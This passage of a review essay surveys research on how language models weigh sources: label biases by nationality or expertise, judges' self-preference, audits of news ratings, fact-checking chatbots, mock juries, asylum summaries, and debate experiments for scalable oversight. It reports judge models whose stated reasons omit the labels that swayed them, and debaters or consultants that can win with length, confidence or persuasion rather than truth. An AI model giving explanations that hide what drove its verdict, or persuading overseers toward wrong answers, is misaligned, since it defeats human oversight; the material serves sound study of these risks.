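Naming "a person from China" as the source lowered agreement in all four models. The effect was largest in DeepSeek, itself a Chinese model, whose ratings were 6.2 points lower across all topics and 24.4 points lower on international relations than when no source was named. On international relations, Grok 2's ratings fell by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by 2.6, while Mistral's fall of 4.5 points was not statistically significant. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, reports a reduction of up to 75% for DeepSeek on subjects such as Taiwan, presumably for particular statements rather than on average.

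The penalty depended on the topic. There was none on the environment. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral rated statements attributed to Chinese authors about one point higher than unlabelled ones, and statements attributed to Americans slightly lower. On healthcare, ratings fell most for statements attributed to Americans, especially when Grok 2 was the judge.

The models' explanations suggest why the penalty moves from one nationality to another. DeepSeek rated a statement in favour of Taiwanese independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from an American. Germani and Spitale infer that the models judge a statement against the view expected from the author's country,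 and are not hostile to any nationality.

It is still poor reasoning, because someone who contradicts their own government's position has, if anything, less obvious reason to be insincere. But the statements were opinions without right answers, and disagreeing with an opinion is different from disbelieving a witness. So the experiment does not show that the same models would reject a Chinese speaker's factual claim.

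Naming a machine as the author barely changed agreement, which fell by 0.85 points in Mistral, 0.53 in DeepSeek and 0.34 in Grok 2, and rose by 0.6 in o3-mini. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Spitale calls this "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content", a strong description of differences below one point. In the three models where agreement fell, it also fell slightly when the named author was "a person". Unlabelled ratings were so close to 100% that a label could lower them much more than it could raise them.

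### Answers from experts, friends and other models

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) used questions with agreed answers, so they could tell when following a source led a model to a wrong answer. They took 300 yes/no questions from each of three collections, covering reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment, and gave them to Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. In the prompt, they attributed a single answer to one, three, five or nine experts, friends or other language models. That answer was right half the time, at random, so it carried no information about the correct answer.

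The table shows how often the four models gave a wrong answer after each of nine sources had given it. The last column shows how often the models were wrong without any advice. This is a rough baseline, because a model that ignores the advice will match a wrong answer whenever it would have made that mistake anyway.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other models | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
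| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

Wrong answers attributed to experts influenced the models much more than wrong answers attributed to other models, which had only a modest effect on the first two kinds of question. But friends had about as little influence as other models, so the models were not simply favouring people over machines.

A second experiment gave the models opposite answers from one person and one other language model. The models changed their original answer 4–13% of the time. When the person was an expert, 81–95% of these changes were towards the person's answer, compared with only 28–40% when the person was a friend, so in the friend condition the models more often sided with the other language model. Bajaj and Tiganj did not include a language model described as an expert, so it is unclear how much of the effect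 depends on the expert being human.

### When deferring to an expert is reasonable

Bajaj and Tiganj call it "harmful conformity" when a model follows wrong advice. That describes the outcome, but whether the model made a mistake depends on what it could have known. Suppose a model answers 89% of yes/no questions correctly, and an expert who is right 80% of the time disagrees with it. If their errors are independent, the probability that the model is right is

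(0.89 × 0.2) / (0.89 × 0.2 + 0.11 × 0.8) ≈ 0.67,

so it should keep its answer. If two such experts both disagree with it, the probability falls to 0.34 and it should switch. If nine do, the model is almost certainly wrong. By this reckoning, the models in the experiment deferred to nine experts too rarely. The experts were no better than a coin toss, but a model that saw one question at a time had no means of discovering that.

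The judge has good reasons to defer less than the calculation suggests. Experts who learned from the same textbooks share some of their errors, so nine of them provide less evidence than nine independent sources. The reading comprehension questions also came with a passage that contained the answer, which makes a report that nine experts contradict the passage less credible. And anyone who can edit a prompt can add the word "expert". The label therefore deserves most weight when the judge can't check the answer and the person who benefits from the verdict did not supply the label.

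A record of past performance is better evidence than a title. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, compared how models respond to each. First, they asked eight models available in mid-2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, to rate from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. The expert for diagnosing a disease, for example, was a cardiologist. The prompt gave no information about how well either performed. All eight models rated the experts higher, by 5 to 31 points on average. The gap grew when "LLM agent" replaced "an algorithm" in the prompt.

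In the second test, the prompt listed ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and told the model to bet $100 on either the expert or the algorithm. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The expert had the better record in half the trials, so a model that read the records correctly would have bet on the expert half the time. The models favoured the algorithm on all six tasks. When the predictions were about heart disease, they chose the algorithm in 53% of trials and the expert in 35%. When the predictions were about whether offenders would reoffend, they chose the algorithm in about 70%. When Bo and colleagues replaced the expert with a second algorithm, the models had no consistent preference, so the labels probably caused the bias.

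The two tests measure different things, so a model could consistently trust cardiologists in general and still bet on a particular algorithm with a better record. But it has no good reason to bet on an algorithm with a worse record, as many of these models did.

Bo and colleagues repeated both tests in January 2026 with six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The table gives the probability that a model bet on the better predictor, calculated from their regression estimates for a typical task. "Smaller" and "larger" refer to the two models tested in each family.

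| Models | Expert was better | Algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| Mid-2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
| January 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
| January 2026, larger | 96% | over 99% |

The remaining preference for algorithms narrowly missed statistical significance. The ratings also no longer favoured experts. On average, five of the six models rated experts and algorithms about equally, and GPT-5 rated algorithms slightly higher. The study's main finding, that models rate experts higher but bet on algorithms, therefore describes models from 2024. The newer models favoured algorithms slightly more in their ratings than in their bets.

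*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, October 2026) set a harder test, with 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions in a row about whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The prompts stated how reliable partners could be and what each action cost, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best action. GPT-5.6 Sol chose it 99% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.8 27B, the weakest of the seven models, chose it about 81% of the time.

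Most of the models checked too often. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for an initial check in 29 of 32 scenarios where none was worth its price. One such check cost 0.30 and reduced expected losses by only 0.046. Still, the best result shows that a current model can weigh a partner's reliability very well when the prompt describes it. A label such as "expert" doesn't specify how reliable the source is, so the model has to infer it.

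### The same labels shown to people and models

Two studies each showed people and models the same labelled texts, but they reached different conclusions about the models. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that both people and judge models trusted a text more when its label named a human author than when it named an AI. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, May 2026) found that labels strongly affected people's judgments of arguments but barely affected models'.

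Nahar and colleagues used comments on news articles, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice merely because it is traditional. They divided 505 Americans into five groups. One group saw no label, and the others saw the comments attributed to a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. Each person rated the logic of 32 comments from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under every label.

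The table gives average ratings. The human raters' figure for sound comments covers all five groups, because the label made little difference to those ratings. The models' figures also combine all labels.

| Judge | Comments with a fallacy | Sound comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no label | 2.40 | 3.84 | 1.44 |
| People, "human" label | 3.35 | 3.84 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | 3.38 | 0.70 |
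| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 | 3.59 | 1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.19 | 2.85 | 0.66 |

The "human" and "human with AI assistance" labels each raised people's ratings of bad arguments by almost a full point. Bad arguments labelled "AI" were rated about the same as those with no label (2.53 against 2.40). In Fricker's terms, human authors received a credibility excess, but AI authors did not suffer a deficit. The "human" label made people less sensitive to bad reasoning rather than more generous to every comment. People who saw either label that mentioned a human finished about three minutes sooner than the others, which suggests that they read less critically.

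The labels had a slight overall effect on the models' ratings, but no two labels produced significantly different ratings after correction for multiple comparisons. Despite this stability, all three models separated sound comments from fallacies less clearly than people who saw no label did, and only Gemini came close.

The disagreement with Sun and colleagues may come from the question each study asked. A fallacy is visible in the text, so a judge can assess the logic without knowing who wrote it. Trust is partly a judgment about the source, so a label has a more obvious role. Nahar and colleagues asked people, but not models, to rate their trust in the commenter, and people's ratings also followed the labels. Their results therefore do not conflict with the finding that labels affect models' ratings of trust.

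*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports that people trusted health information from a language model more than information from human professionals, however it was labelled, but also trusted information more when it was labelled as human. Readers who rely on a human label may therefore pass over the text they would trust more on reading it. The study measured trust, not accuracy, so it cannot show which text deserved more trust.

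### Descriptions of a person's character

A prompt can also describe the person a model has to trust. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) varied three traits that psychologists regard as the basis of trust: competence, benevolence (wishing others well) and integrity (keeping to sound principles). They compared 1,000 people with five models, including GPT-5, in 43,200 simulations. The participants and models rated a senior manager, set the size of a loan or donation, chose how long to travel with a guide, or decided how many hours to leave children with a babysitter.

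Both people and models generally trusted competent and principled characters more, but the effect was stronger in the models. In the manager scenario, describing someone as highly competent instead of incompetent changed the models' scores by an average of 3.58 points and people's by 1.57. In the loan scenario, the correlation between competence and the amount offered was between 0.36 and 0.61 for the models and 0.18 for people. People also tended to form a single impression of someone as good or bad, whereas the models kept the three traits more separate. A judge model might therefore be less likely than a person to mistake competence for honesty, though Lerman and Dover did not test whether people or models believed a character's claims.

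Demographic details affected the models most when money was involved. Most recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman with the same description. They also offered Jewish applicants roughly $2,000 to $14,000 more than Christian ones, depending on the model. The babysitter and travel scenarios showed little such bias.

Lerman and Dover found weaker and less consistent demographic effects in people than in models. But each scenario had an average of only 200 human participants, compared with about 1,700 simulations for each model, and the people's decisions varied more, so the study could easily have missed human biases that it would have detected in a model.

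### A judge's preference for its own writing

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text, or text from similar models, when nothing in the prompt names the author. A judge that usually chooses its own answers is not necessarily biased, because those answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews attempts to separate bias from better quality, including experiments on tasks with checkable answers.

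Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions where exactly one of the two is right. Its own answer is right 60 times, and it chooses that answer 65 times. Most of those choices are correct, and the bias appears only in the errors. If the judge rejects 3 of its 60 right answers and accepts 8 of its 40 wrong ones, its error rate is 5% when its own answer is right and 20% when its own answer is wrong.

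Even this pattern can arise without favouritism. A model that has learned the wrong opening date for a bridge, say 1931, will give that date when it answers and accept it when it judges. It would also accept the date from another model that had made the same mistake. Shared errors could help explain a finding cited in *Who Judges Matters*, that judges favour models that behave like themselves.

Familiarity is another possible cause. Wataoka and colleagues argued in 2024 that judges prefer text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it, and a model's own writing usually has low perplexity. But Panickssery and colleagues found in the same year that models better at recognising their own text favoured it more, which suggests that authorship itself matters.

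*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026) tested these explanations. In its first experiment, the judges scored selections made by models, which removed the stylistic cues a model might use to recognise its own prose. Self-preference was no longer significant after the analysis accounted for the selections' quality and each judge's severity. The second experiment labelled identical selections as the judge's own or another model's, and the scores shifted.

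The paper treats this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a selection is equally familiar under either label. The result shows that a label can have its own effect, but familiarity could still cause self-preference in ordinary prose, where a model's style is present and nobody supplies a label.

Germani and Spitale's ratings show little sign that models generally favor their own statements. When statements had no source label, Mistral and o3-mini agreed slightly more with their own than with other models'. But on the structure of healthcare systems, Grok 2's agreement averaged 89.8% with its own statements and at least 94% with every other model's. Telling a model that it had written a statement lowered agreement in every model except o3-mini.

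Quality therefore seems to explain some, and sometimes all, of what looks like self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* cites other research that adjusted for quality and still found that judges favoured models from their own family. The remaining bias could come from familiarity, shared errors or recognition, but it is not yet clear how much each contributes.

### Whether judges mention the label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a developer could catch these biases by reading the reasons that judges give. The study used six models, the newest from 2025. Each judge chose between two answers to a factual question or two short stories, with 100 pairs of each, and gave a brief reason. In a line after the texts, the researchers labelled each one with its supposed author, then swapped the labels. They measured how much more often a judge chose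 a text when it had the favoured label, and how often the reason mentioned the label.

The judges generally preferred text attributed to experts, followed by other people, language models and unknown sources. Swapping the labels "human" and "LLM" on stories changed a text's win rate by 7 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 16 for GPT-4o and 45 for Gemma 3 27B. On factual questions, the change for GPT-4o was only about 6 points, though this is weak evidence because it comes from 100 pairs. But these labels appeared in no more than 2% of any judge's reasons.

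Other labels had larger effects. Claude 3 Haiku favoured stories labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled as written in 1950 by 71 points, and never mentioned the date. A date could help in judging whether a scientific explanation is outdated, but it is much less relevant to the quality of a story. Qwen3-235B favoured stories by "educated" authors by 74 points and mentioned education in 13% of its reasons.

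The format may partly explain why the judges' reasons didn't mention the source. The judges had to state their choice first and then give one short reason, which left little room to list every influence. DeepSeek, by contrast, cited the author's nationality when it rejected the statement about Taiwan.

Mentioning a label is not good evidence of bias either. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, but swapping "Black" and "White" changed its choices by only 3 points. Searching the explanations for labels would therefore have flagged Qwen for a very small bias and missed one that decided most of Claude 3 Haiku's comparisons.

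## Audits on news outlets, fact-checks and legal cases

Most of the tests described so far use texts that researchers wrote or altered. Audits use material that people have to judge in real life, such as news sites, circulating rumours and legal documents, and compare models' answers with expert ratings or official records. Their error rates are therefore a better guide to how models perform in use. But news sites differ in topic, politics, tone and fame all at once, so researchers can seldom tell which of these caused an error. The expert ratings may also be biased.

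### Ratings of news outlets

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company that assesses outlets on standards such as accuracy, corrections and disclosure of ownership.

The models flagged 85–97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but GPT-4o mini also rejected 32% of the reliable outlets, and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35%. If unreliable outlets are treated as lies in the formulas given earlier, the threshold measure *C* for these two models is between −0.3 and −0.75, a clear bias towards disbelief. By contrast, the chatbots in the earliest lie-detection tests believed almost everything. People may also show different biases in the two tasks. Loru and colleagues cite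 a meta-analysis of 67 studies in which people were more prone to reject accurate information than to believe falsehoods, whereas deception experiments usually find a truth bias.

Among the outlets that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models also rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from text in which extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together. If right-leaning outlets in a given collection are more often unreliable, an outlet's politics are weak evidence of its reliability when the judge knows nothing else about it. But a judge that relies on this evidence will repeatedly mistrust careful conservative newspapers, much as people repeatedly misjudge honest speakers who seem nervous.

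The researchers asked the models for keywords to explain each rating. The models used terms for neutrality, transparency and factual reporting for reliable outlets, and "misinformation", "conspiracy" and "bias" for unreliable ones. When the models had to pick decisive words from the homepage itself, they commonly chose "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for unreliable outlets, and two models often picked "local news" for reliable ones. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, lists "neutral language" and "sensational language" among the most frequent explanations. Keywords that only summarised each homepage overlapped much more between the two groups, so reliable and unreliable outlets seem to cover similar topics in different tones.

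This fits the experiment in which sensational framing made a model less likely to accept a claim. However, the keywords are explanations, and a model may not have used them to reach its rating. Some models did nearly as well without the homepage. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.78 with only the web address and 0.86 with the homepage, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. (F1 combines the share of cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are right, and 1 is perfect.) Much of the verdict may therefore come from what the model already associates with the outlet's name. Reputation is reasonable evidence about a well-known newspaper but little help with a new or obscure one.

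Loru and colleagues also had 50 Italian adults and a set of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same procedure. Each chose and ranked five of six criteria, read an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 Italian outlets that both groups could assess, the agents identified every unreliable outlet but did poorly on reliable ones, while people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. After that, people gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing, while the agents gave more weight to whether a site disclosed its owner.

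This evidence suggests that people rely on style more than models do. But the agents chose their criteria before reading anything, so the ranking reflects what they treated as important in principle. "Sensationalism" appeared often among the other models' keywords, which suggests that tone may still matter when a model reads a page.

### The ratings used as an answer key

An audit cannot be more reliable than the ratings it uses for comparison. Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, asked nine models to rate 20 popular outlets from 0 to 1. They followed the design of *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023), which also audited nine models. The models' ratings of the Bangladeshi outlets had an average correlation of 0.72 with each other but only 0.45 with experts' ratings.

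These "experts" were 32 survey respondents with a background in journalism or media studies, mostly aged 18 to 29. Each outlet's average left out respondents who did not know it, and two outlets received a perfect 1.0. Noise in such ratings limits the correlation any judge can reach with them. The maximum is the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between outlets. If that share were 0.5, a perfect judge would score only about 0.71. The models' agreement with one another is not strong evidence of accuracy either because, as Prama and Islam point out, the models probably learned from much of the same text.

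Prama and Islam also report that models gave outlets linked to the Awami League credibility ratings about 1.5 times as high as those linked to its rival, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party. But the respondents had classed 19 of the 20 outlets as independent, so the party links came mostly from the models. A model's favorable bias toward a newspaper might lead to both a high rating and a particular party label, even if the party had no influence on the rating.

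In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) compared models with political camps as well as experts. They asked three open models about 27 American and 20 German outlets, and took the expert ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The table gives the correlations for the credibility of the American outlets, where 1 means the same ranking, 0 means no relation and −1 means the opposite ranking.

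| Rater | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The models agreed more with Democrats than with Republicans, but so did the experts, and by a wider margin. Wenzel Neves and colleagues therefore suggest that the models' apparent leftward lean may come from matching the experts. Someone who distrusts the experts could reply that the models have copied the experts' lean. Correlations can't settle this, because neither the experts' nor the public's judgments independently measure how often each outlet gets its facts right.

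Some of the reported correlations also could not have come from a single set of ratings. Given how closely Mixtral and Independents each match the experts, their correlation with each other would have to be at least about 0.31, but the reported figure is lower. This is probably because the models answered on a different scale for each comparison, and their rankings changed with the scale. Llama's correlation of −0.24 with Republicans is not good evidence of disagreement either, although the paper marks it as significant. With 27 outlets, a correlation that far from zero would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

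The models may match the experts closely partly because they memorized existing ratings. GPT-OSS named one of the study's rating sources in 1.8% of its explanations and Llama did so in 0.04%, which suggests that both were trained on such ratings. In Germany, the models again followed the experts closely (0.86 to 0.93). The experts' ratings matched those of people who agree with the mainstream media (0.86) but not those of people who reject it (−0.08).

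### Chatbots as fact-checkers

Audits of public chatbots often find more errors in some languages than in others. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots in seven languages. More than half of the answers in Russian and in Chinese contained a false claim or gave no real response (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025, *AI Misinformation Monitor*). In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 AI tools in July 2026 on ten false claims favourable to China. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English. With only ten claims, a single claim that every tool repeated in Mandarin and none repeated in English would produce a gap of about that size.

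NewsGuard (2025) blamed the higher error rates in Russian and Chinese on the low-quality and state-controlled sources that chatbots rely on in those languages, and Lin and Blachez give a similar explanation. A chatbot could weigh evidence identically in Mandarin and English and still make more mistakes in the language where it finds worse evidence. It would have a credibility bias if it believed a claim more readily in Mandarin than in English on the same evidence.

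Refusals are another cause that has little to do with belief. In an August 2026 audit, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. This was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss topics that Beijing considers sensitive. A refusal leaves the user uninformed, but it does not mean the chatbot accepted the claim.

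Sometimes the evidence needed to check a claim does not exist yet. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial. In one, most of the chatbots it asked identified an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. Some chatbots kept giving wrong answers. Others gave correct ones days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, which suggests that they had lacked information. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* likewise concludes that a curated database of evidence is currently the most promising aid to automated fact-checking.

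Failure rates that combine several kinds of problem make causes even harder to identify. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. About 36% of the answers contained a factual error, so most of the failures must have been for other reasons.

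Audits also differ on whether geography and language matter. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports large regional differences in how accurately six chatbots answered questions about emerging news. But MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Chatbots Get Nearly Half of News Content Wrong, Study Finds* describes a study for the European Broadcasting Union in which four assistants misrepresented the news in nearly half of their responses, regardless of language or region. Besides accuracy, the European study assessed context, sourcing and the separation of fact from opinion, which could be equally poor everywhere even if accuracy varied.

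An auditor could separate these causes by turning off a chatbot's web search and giving it the same claim and documents in two languages. If the gap disappeared, retrieval would be the cause. Otherwise, the chatbot would either understand one language less well or accept claims in that language on less evidence. No published audit of deployed chatbots appears to do this, or to report errors by the style of the claim.

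### Models as mock jurors

A jury experiment with models offers more control than these audits but uses a fictional case. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) repeated a 2023 study in which people read an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial. The transcript's 24 versions varied the defendant's race (Black or white), his job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five) and the delay before the report (5, 20 or 35 years). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 gave 2,304 responses in total.

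On average, the models estimated the probability of guilt at 64% and people at 59%, yet the models convicted in 21% of cases and people in 49%. The models therefore seem to have required more certainty before convicting, as a court's standard of proof requires. Their estimates also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points for Claude and 11.8 for o1, compared with 22 to 32 for people. Claude's estimates stayed near 62%, so it would almost never convict if it required much more certainty than that.

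Having five accusers instead of one multiplied the odds of conviction by 18, which corresponds to a rise in convictions from under 4% to about 38%. Sun, Zappalà and colleagues call the underlying reasoning a fallacy. Courts often exclude evidence of other offences because it can prejudice a jury, but such evidence can still be relevant to the truth. Five people who accuse the same man independently are better evidence than one, so this effect is not clearly a credibility bias. The odds of conviction were also 1.6 times as high after a delay of 5 years as after 35, which is not clearly a bias either, since memories fade.

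Race had a clearer effect. The odds of conviction were 1.58 times as high for white defendants as for Black defendants, equivalent to conviction rates of about 24% and 18%. People in the original study had also been harsher on white defendants. Before giving a verdict, the models rated white defendants as less credible and more typical of sex offenders. These ratings statistically explained part of the gap, although they are self-reports. In contrast, the models Hofmann and colleagues tested, which saw only the defendant's dialect, convicted speakers of African American English more often, though the two studies also used different crimes and models.

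When the models read one transcript at a time, they were slightly more likely to convict a defendant who was a dentist than one who was a landscaper. But when o1 compared two versions side by side, it consistently considered the landscaper more likely to be guilty. A bias measured in one format may therefore reverse in another. The experiment can't show which verdicts were right, because the crime in the transcript never happened.

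### Officials' credibility findings in asylum cases

Asylum cases often depend on whether officials believe the applicant, since other evidence is scarce. In *LLMs as annotators of credibility assessment in Danish asylum decisions*, Humblot-Renaux, Jahromi and colleagues (2026) used models to study these judgments, not to make them. The models read written decisions by Denmark's Refugee Appeals Board and labelled whether the Board had assessed the applicant's credibility and, if so, whether it had believed the applicant. The outcome alone does not show this, because the Board can believe an applicant and still decide that the danger at home is too small to justify asylum.

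The researchers tried 21 open models with 30 prompts each, then tested the 15 best combinations of model and prompt on a final set of 200 decisions. These 15 had F1 scores of 84% to 95%, averaged over the three possible labels. Guessing from the outcome scored 53%. A majority vote of the 15 was right in 96% of cases, and an expert considered only two of its eight errors unacceptable. Individual labels could still change with the prompt, and in some models changing the prompt affected the labels more than switching models did.

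Accurate labels could help people look for bias among officials. Suppose the Board disbelieves 50% of applicants from one country and 40% from another, and a model mislabels 4% of the findings in each direction. The measured rates would be 50% and 40.8%, so the gap would shrink only from 10 to 9.2 percentage points. But if the model mislabeled decisions about one country more often, it could create a false gap. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues do not report errors by nationality, and their 200 test cases would be too few to compare many countries.

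### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots in Britain in which a language model summarised transcripts of applicants' interviews, some of them 50 pages or longer, for the officials who decide claims. Officials given the summaries took an average of 23 minutes less to review transcripts, a 32% reduction. According to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the department had not yet put the tool into operational use.

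Quality checks found similar results with and without the tool. But specialists had already removed the 9% of summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the comparison does not show what would happen if officials received every summary. Of the 26 officials who answered the survey, 23% were not fully confident in the summaries they received. The summaries gave no references to the transcript, which made them harder to check. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly, but the pilot was too small to test other groups properly. None of the officials interviewed thought that a summary had influenced a decision, but people may not notice what affects their judgment.

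The evaluation did not measure whether a summary changes how believable an applicant seems. Roshan Melwani, who has interviewed refugees for a human rights law firm, argues in a 2025 essay that it can. A summary may remove the silences and hesitations of someone recounting trauma, and weaken the account by turning "fled" into "left" or "hid" into "stayed". Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that models trained mostly on English and Western text may misinterpret applicants whose first language is not English. Both arguments are plausible, but neither source measures how often these problems occur.

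The effect could also go the other way. Listeners tend to think less of hesitant speakers, so a summary that removes "um" and false starts might help an applicant whom an official would otherwise distrust. A summary could hide a real contradiction, or make an innocent slip look like a lie by putting two conflicting dates next to each other. To test this, researchers could randomly give officials the transcript alone, the transcript with an ordinary summary, or the transcript with a summary that quotes the applicant's key words, and have them rate the applicant's credibility before deciding the claim. Using past cases would avoid experimenting on people whose safety depends on the decision.

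## Experiments with judges of AI debates

Someone judging the work of a more capable AI system may be unable to check it because it is too long or too difficult, whereas an asylum official who doubts a summary can go back to the transcript. Scalable oversight refers to methods by which people or weaker models supervise models more capable than themselves. Researchers have tested several of these methods, and two depend directly on whom the judge believes.

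In debate, two models argue for opposing answers to a question, usually over several rounds, and a judge chooses between them. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer alone, and the judge can often question it. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a comparison for debate. They usually assign the consultant the right answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time.

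Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI models in 2018, in the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A debater who defends a falsehood has to keep the story consistent while an equally capable opponent looks for the flaw. The judge only has to recognise the flaw when the opponent points it out. If this works, models trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth. But it works only if the arguments are what persuade the judge. If length, jargon or a confident tone also persuades the judge, models can learn to win with those.

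### Early results

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The table shows how often the judges chose the correct answer from two options.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
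|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments at a time and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would like best. In debate, this raised the judge's accuracy because it helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. It lowered accuracy in consultancy, where there is no opponent, because consultants with the wrong answer gained more from it than those with the right one.

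Khan and colleagues found that model judges strongly favoured longer arguments and were strongly influenced by where a debater's arguments appeared in the transcript. To suppress these biases, they set strict word limits and ran each debate in both orders. The 76% therefore doesn't show how the same judges would do if debaters could write as much as they liked.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Much of debate's benefit in the story experiment may therefore have come from giving the judge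 missing facts.

Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat when half the consultants have to argue for a wrong answer, so Kenton and colleagues ran a version in which the consultant chose its own answer. The judge was about equally convinced whether the consultant chose a right or a wrong answer. When a debater chose its answer and an opponent argued against it, the judge accepted right answers slightly less often than it did with a consultant, and wrong answers much less often.

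### Checking a claim or taking it on trust

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined what a judge has to do for debate to help when nothing is hidden from the judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles about patterns in grids. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. In debate, a critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, based on its own assessment. Consultancy had no critic. In both, a weaker model judged whether the solution was right.

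The table shows the change in the judge's macro-F1 from consultancy to debate. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge's correct verdicts involved its own checking, such as working through a case. Elasky and colleagues estimated these rates by reviewing the judges' written responses.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
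|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate significantly improved the verdicts in the top three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. In the three that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said as if it were testimony.

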